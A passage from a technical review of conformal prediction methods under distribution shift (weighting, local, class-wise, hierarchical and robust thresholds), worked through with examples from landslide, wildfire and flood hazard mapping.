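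The guarantee holds only as the amount of data grows, and it still requires calibration places for every kind of terrain in the target region. Yang and colleagues proved that, for numerical outcomes, any method that guarantees coverage with a finite sample must produce intervals of infinite average length without prior knowledge of either the density ratio or the outcome's distribution at given features. Estimated weights therefore always depend on the assumption that the ratio has a form the second classifier can learn.

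#### Weighting without a separate calibration set

*JAWS* (Prinster, Liu and Saria, 2022) avoids setting data aside for calibration. It retrains the model once for each labelled place, leaving that place out, and forms the interval from the weighted errors at the omitted places. Nominal 90% intervals have a proven coverage of at least 80%. In tests on five datasets with 200 training examples each, average coverage was above 90% for both neural networks and random forests, and it varied less than with the split version of weighted conformal prediction.

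The tests used numerical outcomes and, in the main experiments, the true weights. The method would need one training run for each of the 238 slope units in the Briga catchment, which is feasible for most classifiers. Its intervals still become very large when the normalised weight of a new place approaches or exceeds α.

#### Beyond covariate shift

The proof of weighted conformal prediction uses the probability that each place on the list is the new one. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) showed in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that the same argument works for any joint distribution with a density, even one where each place depends on all the earlier ones. But the analyst must know this density and evaluate it for every possible order of the places. With 19 calibration places and one new place, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders.

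The calculation becomes manageable when an algorithm chooses each new example using the earlier results and records the probability of each choice. In protein design experiments, the method maintained coverage over several rounds of such choices, although some of its intervals were infinitely wide. Ordinary conformal prediction lost coverage in the same experiments. A landslide survey could meet these conditions by using each season's map to choose the next sites at random, with known probabilities. However, most existing inventories don't record why surveyors visited one slope and not another.

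### Which features to weight on

The features used for weighting can differ from those used by the susceptibility classifier. A feature matters for the weights only if its distribution differs between the regions and it is related to the classifier's errors. Including longitude, for example, would often only produce extreme weights. Weighting by geographical distance is a separate method with a different guarantee.

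A few features are enough to compute the weights in either of two situations. In the first, described by Tibshirani and colleagues, the whole shift works through those features. If surveyors mainly recorded landslides near roads, for example, but the terrain at any given distance from a road is the same in the inventory and on the map, the weights need only the distance to the nearest road. In the second, the errors depend only on those features, however much the others differ. The susceptibility score is not enough by itself, because lowland and highland cells with the same score can have different miss rates. In that case, the score and a terrain class together would be enough.

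With a few terrain classes, the weights are ratios of area shares. The analyst can print them in a table, where a geologist can see whether any class has too few calibration places. If an omitted feature matters, the weights leave part of the shift uncorrected. For most inventories, two or three well-chosen features are probably still better than twenty, because extreme weights can cause larger errors than a minor omission. Comparing the thresholds from a short and a longer list of features shows how much the choice matters.

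Bernardini's 2026 master's thesis, *Weighted Conformal Classification for Hyperspectral Mineral Mapping*, applies this approach to an extreme case. Bernardini trained a random forest on laboratory spectra of minerals and applied it to 47,500 pixels of an aerial image of Cuprite, a mining district in Nevada. Each spectrum had 187 wavelength bands, too many to estimate the density ratio reliably, so Bernardini reduced them to a single number, the first principal component, which is the combination of bands that varies most in the laboratory data. The effective sample size was about 58, or 46% of the 126 calibration spectra.

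| Result at a nominal 95% | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Empty sets | 22.9% | 0% |
| Sets with one label | 70.6% | 13.9% |
| Average number of labels per set | 0.84 | 2.53 |

The weighted sets are larger, but it is unclear whether they contain the right mineral 95% of the time, because the image has no labels for individual pixels. They may not, because a pixel about 20 metres across usually contains several minerals, while a laboratory spectrum comes from one sample, so the relation between spectrum and label has probably changed as well. A single principal component may also miss differences that affect the errors. With 40 classes, a set of two or three labels is still informative, but on a two-label susceptibility map, a similar rise in the threshold could turn empty sets into sets with both labels, leaving those cells just as undecided.

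Susceptibility mappers can test their weights in a way that Bernardini could not, because their inventories have labels. They can repeat the audit described earlier with weighting, estimating the weights for each held-out catchment from its features alone. If weighting brings coverage close to 90% in most catchments, the chosen features are probably adequate. If coverage stays low despite a large effective sample size, either an important feature is missing or the probability of an event given the features has changed, and weighting by the available features cannot fix either problem.

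## Calibrating separately by location, class or region

In the lowland and highland example, weighting restores average coverage in the target region but leaves highland coverage at 88%. An analyst who wants 90% in both needs more than one threshold. Some methods compute a threshold for each location from nearby calibration places. Others use separate thresholds for events and non-events, or for each terrain or basin.

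### Weights that fall with distance

Lou, Luo and Meng (2024), in *GeoConformal Prediction*, compute a threshold for every location by giving nearby calibration places more weight. With the Gaussian decay they use, a calibration place at distance d from the new place gets the weight

exp(−d² / 2b²)

where b is a bandwidth that the analyst chooses. A place at distance b gets 61% of the weight of one at the new location itself, and a place at distance 3b gets about 1%. The software then computes q from the weighted nonconformity scores, much as in weighted conformal prediction.

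Calibrating by location allows two cells with the same susceptibility score to have different intervals, whereas a single q gives them the same interval. When Lou and colleagues interpolated temperatures in Los Angeles County, ordinary conformal prediction gave every test station an interval of length 1.15, while distance weights gave lengths from 0.3 to 1.5. However, they used only 10% of their 90 stations for calibration, so all this variation comes from the errors at nine stations.

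In their main test on real data, they predicted house prices in Seattle. Their nominal 90% intervals contained 93.67% of the test prices and took less than half a second to compute. Bootstrap intervals contained at most 81.00%, even with 2,000 retrained models, and took about 525 seconds.

This result does not show that the distance weights helped. The test houses were in the same city as the calibration houses, where ordinary split conformal prediction should also cover about 90%, and Lou and colleagues did not report its coverage. The bootstrap was also at a disadvantage because they built its prediction intervals by adding errors from the model's own training data, which are usually smaller than errors at new houses.

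#### The claim of coverage at each location

The proof by Lou and colleagues assumes a local form of weighted exchangeability and concludes only that average coverage is at least 90%. It does not establish the guarantee they state, which is that the interval at each location contains the outcome with a probability of at least 90%, given that location's coordinates. No method could guarantee this without further assumptions, because coordinates are continuous features. The proof also reserves some weight for the new location, but their published algorithm leaves that weight out.

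Distance weights use distance as a substitute for the density ratio, but the two can be very different. In the lowland and highland example, every highland calibration place has a density ratio of 4, wherever it is. Distance weighting gives a highland place and a lowland place the same weight if both are one kilometre from the cell being predicted. A highland cell at the edge of a well-surveyed plain would therefore get its threshold mostly from lowland errors.

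Hore and Barber (2023) explain in *Conformal prediction with local weights* that weights centred on a cell give a threshold that is right for a random place drawn from the cell's surroundings, but not necessarily for the cell itself. As a result, even average coverage can fail.

Suppose 65% of places are in a central town and 7% are in each of five small valleys around it. The analyst gives equal weight to all calibration places within a fixed radius, which reaches from each valley to the town but not to the other valleys. The nonconformity score is 0.1 everywhere in the town and 0.3 everywhere in the valleys. For a valley cell, the town supplies 65/72 of the weight, just over 90%, so q is 0.1 and the prediction set misses the outcome. For a town cell, all places count and q is 0.3. Coverage is 100% in the town, zero in the valleys and 65% overall. Ordinary conformal prediction would use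 q = 0.3 everywhere and cover every place.

Leying Guan proved that average coverage with such weights can be arbitrarily low or high. Guan corrects this by adjusting the quantile level to restore the intended average coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues expect the corrected method to have approximately the right coverage near each location as well, but note that proving this requires strong technical conditions.

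The limit on coverage loss described earlier is another reason to weight calibration places by distance. If the analyst treats the locations as fixed and includes a weight for the new place, each calibration place contributes to the possible loss in proportion to its weight. The loss is small if nonconformity scores at the heavily weighted places have nearly the same distribution as at the new place. This is plausible for neighbours on the same hillside, but not for the town and its valleys.

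### Localising around a random point

Hore and Barber found a way to keep the local weights and still prove a guarantee. Their method centres the weights on a random point near the new place. In its simplest form, with a radius h, it has three steps:

1. Draw a random centre from the disc of radius h around the new place.
2. Give equal weight to all calibration places within h of that centre, and ignore the others.
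3. Give the new place the same weight, assign it a nonconformity score of infinity, and take the 90% threshold as usual.

This works because every place within h of the centre was equally likely to produce that centre. Given only the centre, the new place is therefore a random draw from the places in that disc, which makes it exchangeable with the calibration places there. If the kernel falls off gradually, it is the exact density ratio of a covariate shift, so the guarantee for weighted conformal prediction applies without estimated weights.

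In the example with the town and valleys, the random centre for a valley cell sometimes falls on the far side of the valley, out of range of the town, so only valley places are close enough to count and q is 0.3. This happens often enough to bring average coverage up to at least 90%.

#### Coverage in part of the map

Hore and Barber also proved a guarantee for smaller areas. If places are spread evenly over the map, coverage inside a circle of radius r is at least

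1 − α − [1 − (1 − 2h/r)²]

The loss comes from cells near the edge of the circle, whose thresholds depend partly on places outside it. A small h reduces this loss, but at the 90% level the new cell gets both labels if fewer than nine calibration places lie within h of the random centre.

A typical inventory cannot meet both needs. Suppose 600 calibration places are spread evenly over a region of 100 by 100 kilometres. A disc must have a radius of about 6.9 kilometres to contain nine of them on average. The formula then guarantees only 42% coverage in a circle with a radius of 50 kilometres, which fills most of the region, whereas average coverage of 90% over the whole region already implies at least 87% there. With 60,000 calibration places, h could be about 0.7 kilometres, and the formula would guarantee 64% coverage in a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres, where the average alone guarantees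 no coverage.

Coverage in the experiments was much better than these worst cases. Hore and Barber simulated data with up to 50 features and compared coverage in the inner and outer halves of the feature space, using an effective sample size of 50. Except with very few features, the randomised method was within about one percentage point of 90% in both halves, while Guan's version was about three points off. They also predicted the age of 4,177 abalone from shell measurements, and the randomised method had nearly equal coverage for males, females and infants.

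The random centre is awkward on a printed map because neighbouring cells with the same features can get different sets, and a second run gives a different map. Fixing the seed makes the map reproducible but no less arbitrary. The guarantee also averages over possible centres and calibration sets, whereas *Beyond Marginal Validity* (2026) examines the set that a single analyst obtains. Guan's version may be the better compromise for planners because it keeps average coverage and always gives the same result for the same data.

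Sen and Saha use the errors at nearby places, rather than local weights, to predict the error at a new place. For numerical outcomes, their method has exact average coverage if the analyst's model of the spatial correlation is correct and the errors have an elliptical distribution, such as the normal distribution. Errors on a susceptibility map cannot have an elliptical distribution, because only two errors are possible at a given score.

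### Inside and beyond the sampled area

Local thresholds are most useful where calibration places surround the new cell. Suppose the classifier makes larger errors in the southern half of a region, so that a single threshold gives 97% coverage in the northern half and 83% in the southern half. With a Gaussian bandwidth of 10 kilometres, cells well inside either half get a threshold based almost entirely on errors from that half, and coverage in both moves towards 90%. However, local thresholds are less precise. With 600 calibration places in 10,000 square kilometres, each local threshold has an effective sample size of about 75, so the standard deviation of coverage is about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for a single threshold from all 600.

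If the target cell is 300 kilometres from the nearest calibration place and 301 kilometres from the next, the same bandwidth gives the second place only 5% of the weight of the first, and places beyond it almost none. The threshold is therefore the nonconformity score of a single place at the edge of the inventory. If the classifier happened to be right about that place, the whole target region could get narrow intervals.

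This happens because the algorithm of Lou and colleagues weights calibration places only relative to one another. If the software also included the new place, with its weight of 1, the nearest calibration place would have a weight of e⁻⁴⁵⁰ and almost no influence. The threshold would be infinite and the cell would get both labels, which fairly reflects how little the inventory can show there. A bandwidth of 1,000 kilometres would avoid the infinite threshold, but the weights would then be almost equal and the result almost the same as with ordinary conformal prediction.

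#### Neighbours in features

A cell far from the calibration places may still have close neighbours among them if the analyst measures distance in features such as slope and rock type. A highland cell would then get its threshold mainly from highland calibration places, even if they were 300 kilometres away. This approach again assumes a pure covariate shift.

*Multi-source conformal prediction* (Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury, 2026) extends the randomised method to several source regions, each with its own model and calibration set. For a new place, the method draws a random centre near the place's features, finds the region with the highest density of training examples around that centre, and uses that region's model and errors.

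They tested it on satellite images from Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania, which a classifier sorted into 62 categories. A neural network reduced each image to 16 numbers, which the method used to find neighbouring images. At a nominal 90%, coverage averaged 88.59% over 50 repetitions, with a median of about seven labels per set. Coverage was near or above 90% in Africa, the Americas and Oceania. It was lower in Asia and Europe, even though the sets there were larger.

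All five regions supplied calibration images, so the experiment did not test the method on a new region. The theory assumes a pure covariate shift and requires every kind of place in the target to occur in at least one source, although the target can have a mix of features that no combination of the sources would produce. The guarantee permits some loss of coverage, which grows with the kernel width and with the share of target places that have few neighbours in any source.

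### Separate thresholds for events and non-events

An analyst can also calibrate the two classes separately. This is a form of Mondrian conformal prediction, a name for any version that divides the data into categories and calibrates each one alone. The analyst takes one threshold, q₁, from the values of 1 − p(x) at calibration places with an event, and another, q₀, from the values of p(x) at those without. The prediction set for a new place includes

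- label 1 if 1 − p(x) ≤ q₁
- label 0 if p(x) ≤ q₀

Each label is now in the set at least 90% of the time when it is the true label. In the earlier example of 10,000 places, a single threshold covered only 50 of the 500 event places. Suppose the scores of the other 450 are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. With separate thresholds, q₁ is about 0.66, so the sets include label 1 for every score above about 0.34 and cover 450 of the 500 event places. Coverage of non-event places is also 90%.

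A map made this way can still have either two-label sets or empty sets, but not both. If q₀ + q₁ is at least 1, scores between 1 − q₁ and q₀ get both labels. If the sum is less than 1, scores between q₀ and 1 − q₁ get an empty set. This undecided band need not be centred on 0.5 and can fall at the low scores where most rare events are found.

In the example, the set {1} applies to 450 event places and possibly as many as 550 non-event places, so the chance of an event at a place with that set could be as low as 45%. Planners could easily misread {1} as a 90% chance of an event, but the 90% refers to how often event places get the label 1.

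#### Why the thresholds survive a label shift

A label shift leaves the features within each class unchanged, so coverage within each class does not change either. Overall coverage in the target region is

(share of events × coverage of events) + (share of non-events × coverage of non-events)

If both coverages are at least 90%, their weighted average is too, whatever the shares are. Hore and colleagues make the same point about mixtures of groups in general.

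Separate thresholds therefore remove the effect of oversampling events in the inventory, even if the analyst does not know the true share of events. In the earlier example where coverage fell from 90% in a balanced sample to about 83% in the landscape, separate thresholds would keep it at 90% or above.

The thresholds are no longer valid if the distribution of features within a class changes. If the analyst chose only non-event places far from recorded events, q₀ comes from places that are unusually easy to classify and will be too low for the whole landscape. A covariate shift also changes the features within each class, since event places in a more mountainous target region are more mountainous too.

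Under pure covariate shift, the analyst can correct for this by applying the density-ratio weights w(x) within each class. Among event places, the density ratio is w(x) multiplied by the ratio of the two regions' event rates. The ratio of event rates is the same for every event place, so it cancels when the analyst normalises the weights. The same holds for non-event places. The analyst therefore doesn't need the target region's event rate or a second set of weights.

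#### The cost when events are few

When the number of calibration events is close to the minimum of nine, a single unusual event can determine which labels are included across the map. Suppose an inventory has 50 landslides and the analyst keeps ten for calibration. The formula then sets q₁ to the largest of the ten nonconformity scores. If someone recorded one of these landslides on flat ground by mistake, and the classifier gave that place a score of 0.02, q₁ would be 0.98. The prediction set for every cell with a score of 0.02 or more would then include the label 1.

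Separate thresholds also usually make the prediction sets larger, because the analyst can no longer offset missed events with easy non-events. Most planners would probably accept this, since a single threshold mainly misses events, which the map is supposed to show. However, a threshold based on only ten events is very unreliable.

### Limiting the share of missed fires

For evacuation planning, limiting missed events matters more than covering both classes equally. Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction by setting a threshold that keeps an expected loss below a chosen level. The loss can be anything that does not rise as the prediction sets grow, such as the share of burning pixels the map does not flag.

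*Conformal Risk Control for Safety-Critical Wildfire Evacuation Mapping* (Dayan, 2026) applied this to predictions of where a wildfire will be burning the next day. The data were 18,545 patches of 64 by 64 pixels from wildfires in the United States, with 15% used for calibration and 15% for testing. Dayan set the cut-off so that about 5% of all the fire pixels in the calibration patches scored below it. This is the same as computing q₁ at a 95% level and ignoring q₀.

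One of the three models was tabular and treated each pixel separately. The other two were spatial models, which also used the surrounding pixels.

| Model | Fire pixels caught at a cut-off of 0.5 | Fire pixels missed after calibration | Pixels flagged after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (tabular) | 7.2% | 5.9% | 62.6% |
| U-Net (spatial) | 39.0% | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Graph network with U-Net (spatial) | 71.5% | 5.2% | 15.1% |

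After calibration, all three models missed roughly the same share of fire pixels, but the tabular model had to flag more than four times as much land because it was worse at separating burning pixels from the rest. The cut-offs needed were only 0.002 for the U-Net and 0.003 for the tabular model, which shows that the usual 0.5 is unsuitable for rare events.

The share of missed fire was slightly above the 5% limit for every model. The excess is small enough to be sampling error, but the guarantee would not strictly hold even on average, because Dayan pooled the pixels from all the patches and pixels in the same patch are not independent. Dayan suggests computing the share missed in each patch and calibrating on those 2,781 values instead. This would also give small fires more influence. With pooled pixels, a few large fires can dominate the average while the map misses much of a small one.

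The rounding in Dayan's formula matters for small inventories. With m fire pixels, Dayan sets the cut-off at the score in position α(m + 1), rounded up. The position should be rounded down so that a new fire pixel has at most a 5% chance of falling below the cut-off. The difference is negligible with thousands of pixels. With ten events, however, rounding up gives the lowest of the ten scores, and a new event has a one in eleven (9%) chance of falling below it. Rounding down gives position zero, so the analyst must flag every cell.

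The number of false alarms depends on how rare fire is, and Dayan's figures for this are inconsistent. The share stated in the text is about 5% of pixels. But at a cut-off of 0.5, the U-Net caught 39.0% of the fire pixels while flagging only 0.7% of all pixels, which is possible only if less than 2% were burning. The constants reported for another part of the study imply about 1.3%. If 1.3% is right, about one in twelve pixels flagged by the calibrated U-Net would burn, and about one in fifty flagged by the tabular model.

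Dayan also tried to divide each map into zones to evacuate, monitor or leave alone, using a single rule that combined the losses from both kinds of error. Because almost all pixels are non-fire, the allowance for changes in the fire rate pushed the lower cut-off to zero, so no pixel qualified as safe to leave alone. Dayan proposes calibrating the two cut-offs separately in future work. This would be similar to using q₁ and q₀ and monitoring the two-label cells.

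### A threshold for each terrain or basin

If an analyst can name the groups in advance, the simplest way to get 90% coverage in each is to calibrate it using only its own places. In the lowland and highland example, the highland threshold would come from the 200 highland calibration places and the lowland threshold from the other 800. Coverage would then be 90% in both groups, and so in any region made up of the two, without a density ratio. This still assumes that highland places in the target region resemble those in the calibration set. If they are steeper, the analyst can reweight within the group.

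Terrain classes are usually more useful groups than basins when the map extends beyond the inventory. A new basin has no calibration places from which to set its own threshold, but all of its terrain may belong to classes that already have thresholds. Inside the surveyed area, basins are the better choice if the cause of the event differs between them in ways the map layers do not record.

Groups quickly become too small when the analyst also separates events from non-events. An inventory of 3,000 places with five non-events for every event has 500 events. If a fifth of those are set aside for calibration and there are five terrain classes, the classes average 20 calibration events each, and the rarer ones may have fewer than nine.

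*Distribution-free flash-flood human-impact forecasting under temporal covariate shift* combined group thresholds with density-ratio weights, which correct for changes in the features over time. It used data on 6,137 flash floods in Texas from 2005 to 2019, of which 1.86% were harmful, and held out the last two years for testing. Weighting reduced the false-positive rate from 48.4% to 13.8% while catching a similar share of the harmful floods.

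The group results were much less certain. The researchers planned to group by quartiles of density, but there were too few harmful floods, so they merged some of the quartiles. Even then, the lower confidence limit for the share of harmful floods caught was only 21.3% in the worst group. They estimate that showing a share of 80% to 90% in every group would take another 50 to 100 harmful floods. With the type of confidence interval they used, even a method that caught every harmful flood in a group would need 16 of them for a lower limit of 80%, and 35 for 90%.

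Analysts may also want to combine density-ratio weights with location weights. *GeoDose-CP* warns against multiplying weights built separately for a shift and for spatial dependence. The product is generally not the correct weight, because exchanging two places changes both factors together.

### Whole regions as the exchangeable unit

None of these groupings gives a threshold for a new region that differs from the sampled ones in unknown ways. A coverage guarantee for such a region requires evidence of how much regions differ, and each sampled region counts as only one observation of that. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) develops a conformal method for this case. It assumes that regions are exchangeable with one another and that places within each region are too, so the new region should be like a random draw from the same collection as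 the calibration regions.

With K calibration regions, the method gives each region a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its places, so a region with 2,000 landslides has no more influence than one with 50. The method assigns the remaining 1/(K + 1), for the new region, to a nonconformity score of infinity. The threshold is again the smallest score at which the cumulative weight reaches 90%.

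With ten regions, the weight at infinity is 1/11, or 9.1%, which uses up almost all of the 10% error allowance before any actual errors are counted. The threshold must then be high enough to cover 99% of the calibration places, averaged over regions.

| Calibration regions | Weight at infinity | Share of calibration places the threshold must cover |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.1% | No finite threshold |
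| 9 | 10.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 99% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 94.5% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 91.8% |

On a two-label map, a threshold that covers 99% of places is below 0.5 only if the classifier is about 99% accurate. With a typical classifier, most cells in the eleventh region would get both labels. The ten calibration regions also have to be separate from the training regions. An analyst who has only ten regions and uses five for training and five for calibration gets no finite threshold. A jackknife version retrains the classifier without each region in turn, so that every region is used for both training and calibration, but its proven coverage is only 80% at a nominal 90%.

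#### A promise about most of a region

The 90% in this method is an average over possible new regions, so coverage in any one of them could be far lower. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a guarantee that is more useful to someone responsible for a single region. With a probability of at least 90%, the sets contain the outcome at 90% or more of the places in that region.

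Their method first computes an ordinary 90% threshold for each calibration region, then applies the conformal formula again to those thresholds. With ten regions, the formula gives position ⌈0.9 × 11⌉ = 10, so the new region gets the largest of the ten thresholds. If the largest is 0.88, from a region where the classifier did badly, every cell in the new region with a score between 0.12 and 0.88 gets both labels.

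An analyst can get smaller prediction sets by using a lower threshold, but 90% coverage in the new region then becomes less certain. The second-largest threshold achieves that coverage with a probability of at least 9/11 (82%), and the sixth-smallest with a probability of at least 6/11 (55%). A planner may find it easier to weigh these probabilities against the size of the undecided area than to work from a single map at a fixed level.

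Duchi and colleagues compared this method with a jackknife version on brain-chemistry measurements and species classification. The jackknife version tended to give smaller sets when there were few regions, and the split version did better when there were many. Because both could be too cautious, the researchers also proposed resizing the sets with a small amount of information from the new region. They proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage for each particular region.

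The assumption that regions are exchangeable is hard to defend for many susceptibility maps. Surveyors tend to choose catchments where a storm has just caused landslides, but a planner may need a map for a catchment with no recorded landslides. In Himachal Pradesh, four blocks with mostly rain-fed floods would be a poor guide to a fifth where floods come from glacial lakes, yet the method assumes that all five come from the same population. Four or five blocks are also too few to give a finite threshold.

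A few labels from the new region can help more than data from several additional regions. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers the case where some places in the new region have labels, and lets their number be set separately from the sizes of the other regions. With 50 randomly chosen labelled places, an analyst could instead compute a threshold from the new region alone. Coverage would average 90%, with a standard deviation of about four percentage points. A separate threshold for events would take far more work because it needs at least nine events. If 2% of cells have an event, finding nine takes about 450 randomly chosen cells.

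## When the relation between terrain and event changes

Suppose two valleys have the same terrain, with 80% gentle cells and 20% steep ones. In the first valley, which has an inventory, 4% of gentle cells and 30% of steep cells fail, and the classifier's scores match these rates. With a large calibration set, q is 0.3, every cell gets the set {0}, and coverage is 90.8%. In the second valley, weak clay that no map layer records raises the failure rate of steep cells to 60%, and coverage is 84.8%.

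Weighted conformal prediction can't correct this. The density ratio is 1 for every cell, so the weighted threshold is still 0.3. The right threshold for the second valley is 0.7, which gives both labels to the steep cells. If only 10% of the steep cells failed there, the old threshold would give 94.8% coverage and would not need raising. The features would be the same in both cases, so we can tell the two cases apart only with records of which slopes failed.

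### What unlabelled data leave open

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, proved a general version of this for coverage within each class. If any kind of shift is possible, even unlimited labelled data from the calibration region and unlimited unlabelled data from the target region are compatible with target regions that need different thresholds.

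Their proof compares two such regions. For example, landslides on steep slopes might affect 5% of all cells in both regions, while old river terraces make up another 20% of cells and have much lower scores. All the terrace cells fail in one region and none fail in the other. Where they all fail, terraces account for 20 of every 25 events. The sets may miss at most 2.5 of those 25 events, so they must include the label 1 in at least 87.5% of terrace cells. A method without target labels can't tell the two regions apart, so it must include the label just as often where the terraces are stable, even though the extra label is useless there.

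A map that assigns both labels to every location would cover both classes without any target labels, so the result only limits maps meant to be informative. It also doesn't apply if the analyst can justify assuming covariate shift or label shift, because either assumption rules out some of the competing versions.

Han and colleagues also tested how well separate class thresholds from the old data work after real shifts, at a nominal 90%.

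| Shift | Coverage of the worst class, one threshold | Coverage of the worst class, separate thresholds | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean to corrupted photographs, 100 classes | 38.7% | 66.9% | 2.56 to 3.61 |
| Sketches to photographs, 345 classes | 45.6% | 61.7% | 4.88 to 13.93 |
| Human actions in a different dataset, 5 classes | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.72 to 0.75 |

Separate thresholds helped with the corrupted photographs and did almost nothing for the human actions. For the sketches, they helped the worst class, but average coverage over the weakest tenth of classes fell from 86.9% to 78.0%. The old thresholds did not indicate which result to expect.

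### Widening the intervals without target labels

An analyst without target labels can decide how large a shift to guard against and use a threshold that is safe for every shift up to that size. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, describe the size with two numbers. A share ρ of places may change in any way at all, and at the remaining places the nonconformity score may rise by at most ε. With a large calibration set, the safe threshold is

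q = (quantile of the calibration scores at level 1 − α + ρ) + ε

In the worst case, every score rises by ε and a further share ρ of places moves from inside the threshold to outside it. Adding ε to the threshold cancels the rise, and covering an extra share ρ of the calibration places makes up for the places that moved. When the calibration set is small, the formula covers a slightly larger share. With ρ = 0.05 and nominal coverage of 90%, it needs at least 39 calibration places.

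For a two-label map, ρ matters more than ε when event probabilities change. If a slope that scores 0.1 fails when it would otherwise have held, its nonconformity score rises from 0.1 to 0.9, a change much larger than any reasonable ε. A small ε is better suited to slight changes in the scores themselves, such as those caused by a different elevation model in the target region.

The table shows the method applied to the two valleys with ε = 0. Here ρ is the distance between the two valleys' nonconformity scores.

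| Steep cells that fail in the second valley | Coverage with q = 0.3 | ρ | Safe threshold | Steep cells | Gentle cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90.8% | 0 | 0.3 | {0} | {0} |
| 60% | 84.8% | 0.06 | 0.7 | both labels | {0} |
| 80% | 80.8% | 0.10 | 1 | both labels | both labels |

In the last row, a threshold of 0.7 would have been enough, but the method must also allow for other shifts of the same size, including ones in which gentle slopes fail. At a 90% level, any ρ of 0.10 or more gives both labels everywhere. In the earlier audit example with ten catchments, coverage in the three worst was 85%, 78% and 63%. Protecting the catchment at 85% would take a ρ of at least 0.05, and protecting the one at 78% would take at least 0.12, which makes the map uninformative because every location gets both labels.

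*Robust Validation* (2020) measures the size of a shift with an f-divergence, a family of measures based on the ratio between the probabilities in the two regions. The safe threshold is again an ordinary quantile at a higher level, which depends only on the chosen divergence, its radius and α. For the chi-square divergence with radius r, a threshold that covers a share β of the calibration region can cover as little as

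β − √(2rβ(1 − β))

of the target region. To keep this at 90%, β must be 93.5% for a radius of 0.01, 96.1% for 0.05 and 99.2% for 0.5. The level never reaches 100%, because this divergence rules out target places with nonconformity scores that could not occur in the calibration region. Aolaritei and colleagues regard that restriction as a weakness, since a new region can contain entirely new conditions.

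#### Choosing the radius

Aolaritei and colleagues first tested their method on images they had altered themselves, so they knew the size of the shift. They set ρ to the share of labels they corrupted and ε to twice the largest noise they added to a pixel. Their method's coverage stayed at or above 90%, while ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the alterations grew. They tuned the radius for the chi-square method by trial because the existing ways to estimate it are complex and rest on restrictive assumptions. This was difficult because coverage was very sensitive to the radius.

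The next experiment used wildlife photographs from new camera sites, where the size of the shift was unknown. Across a grid of ε and ρ values, the best combinations that reached 90% coverage gave sets of about seven labels out of 182. So a useful radius existed, but the search for it used labelled test photographs, which an analyst without target labels doesn't have.

According to *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), a radius chosen by rule of thumb still protects against every distribution within it, but gives no guarantee for the actual distribution. For mapmakers, the losses in held-out catchments are probably the best guide to choosing the radius. The map legend should then state the condition, for example that the 90% coverage holds if the distribution of nonconformity scores differs by no more than five percentage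 points.

#### Estimating the possible loss

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* uses unlabelled target data to calculate an upper limit on the average loss of coverage across all nominal levels from 0 to 100%. A place's nonconformity score depends on its unknown label, but the classifier gives a score for each possible label, and the true score must lie between the smallest and the largest. The method collects the places' smallest scores into one distribution and their largest into another, then compares each distribution with the calibration scores using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that the values in one distribution must move to match the other.

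The paper acknowledges that these limits can be loose, and on a two-label map they constrain coverage very little. A cell's smallest value is at most q when its set has at least one label, and its largest value is at most q only when its set has both. For a given q, the unlabelled data therefore show only that coverage lies between the share of two-label sets and the share of non-empty sets. In the second valley every set is {0}, so coverage could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

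A tighter alternative uses one label drawn at random and one drawn from the classifier's own probabilities. The true scores usually lie between the resulting distributions, but this is not guaranteed. The paper mainly uses the limits to learn weights for the calibration data, choosing the weights that make the limit as small as possible. This reduced the coverage loss in its experiments. In the two valleys, however, this method would learn the same weights whatever share of the steep cells failed.

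### Assuming that the ranking stays the same

In *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift*, Wang and Qiao (2025) allow event probabilities to change between regions as long as their order stays the same. If one type of slope is more likely to fail than another in the calibration region, it must also be more likely to fail in the target region. The two valleys meet this condition because steep cells are more dangerous in both. The Tescio and Carpina catchments would not meet it, because forest had opposite associations with slope failure there.

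The method needs some labelled places from the target region:

1. Train the classifier on half of the labelled data from the old region.
2. For each class, combine the other half with the labelled target places of that class.
3. Estimate a density ratio for each class. For events, this is how much more common given features are among event places in the target region than among event places in the old one.
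4. Use these ratios to compute a weighted threshold for each class.

The exact weights involve every possible ordering of the places, but Wang and Qiao use an algebraic identity that makes the calculation manageable. Their theorem gives at least 90% coverage in each class if the ratios are correct. The assumption about order keeps the sets small by ensuring that the old classifier still ranks target places sensibly. A weaker version of the assumption requires only that each place stays on the same side of the threshold.

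In a simulation with three classes, average coverage was 90.3% with estimated ratios and 81.1% with weighted conformal prediction. On 1,013 records of maternal health risk, the figures were 89.8% and 83.4%. Wang and Qiao had reassigned the labels in both datasets so that their assumption held fully or at most of the levels. The results therefore show the benefit when the assumption holds, but do not measure how often that happens.

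They also calibrated on the target labels alone, which gave 88.5% coverage in the simulation and 85.4% on the health records. This comparison is probably unfair, because the rule as printed rounds in the wrong direction, as Dayan's did for wildfires. Calibrating on target labels should give at least 90% coverage on average with any classifier, but with 50 calibration examples in a class, the printed rule would give about 88%.

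Step 3 is the main obstacle for a landslide map because it requires enough labelled landslides in the target region to describe their features. With that many, an analyst could often calibrate a new threshold directly.

### How many target labels a new threshold needs

An analyst who has labels for randomly chosen cells in the target region can compute a new q from them without assuming anything about how the regions differ. At a 90% level, q is finite only with at least nine labels. Coverage follows a Beta distribution whose standard deviation with n labels is roughly √(0.09/(n + 2)), so reducing it to one percentage point takes about 900 labels.

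| Target labels | Standard deviation of coverage (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 9 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 3.0 |
| 225 | 2.0 |
| 900 | 1.0 |

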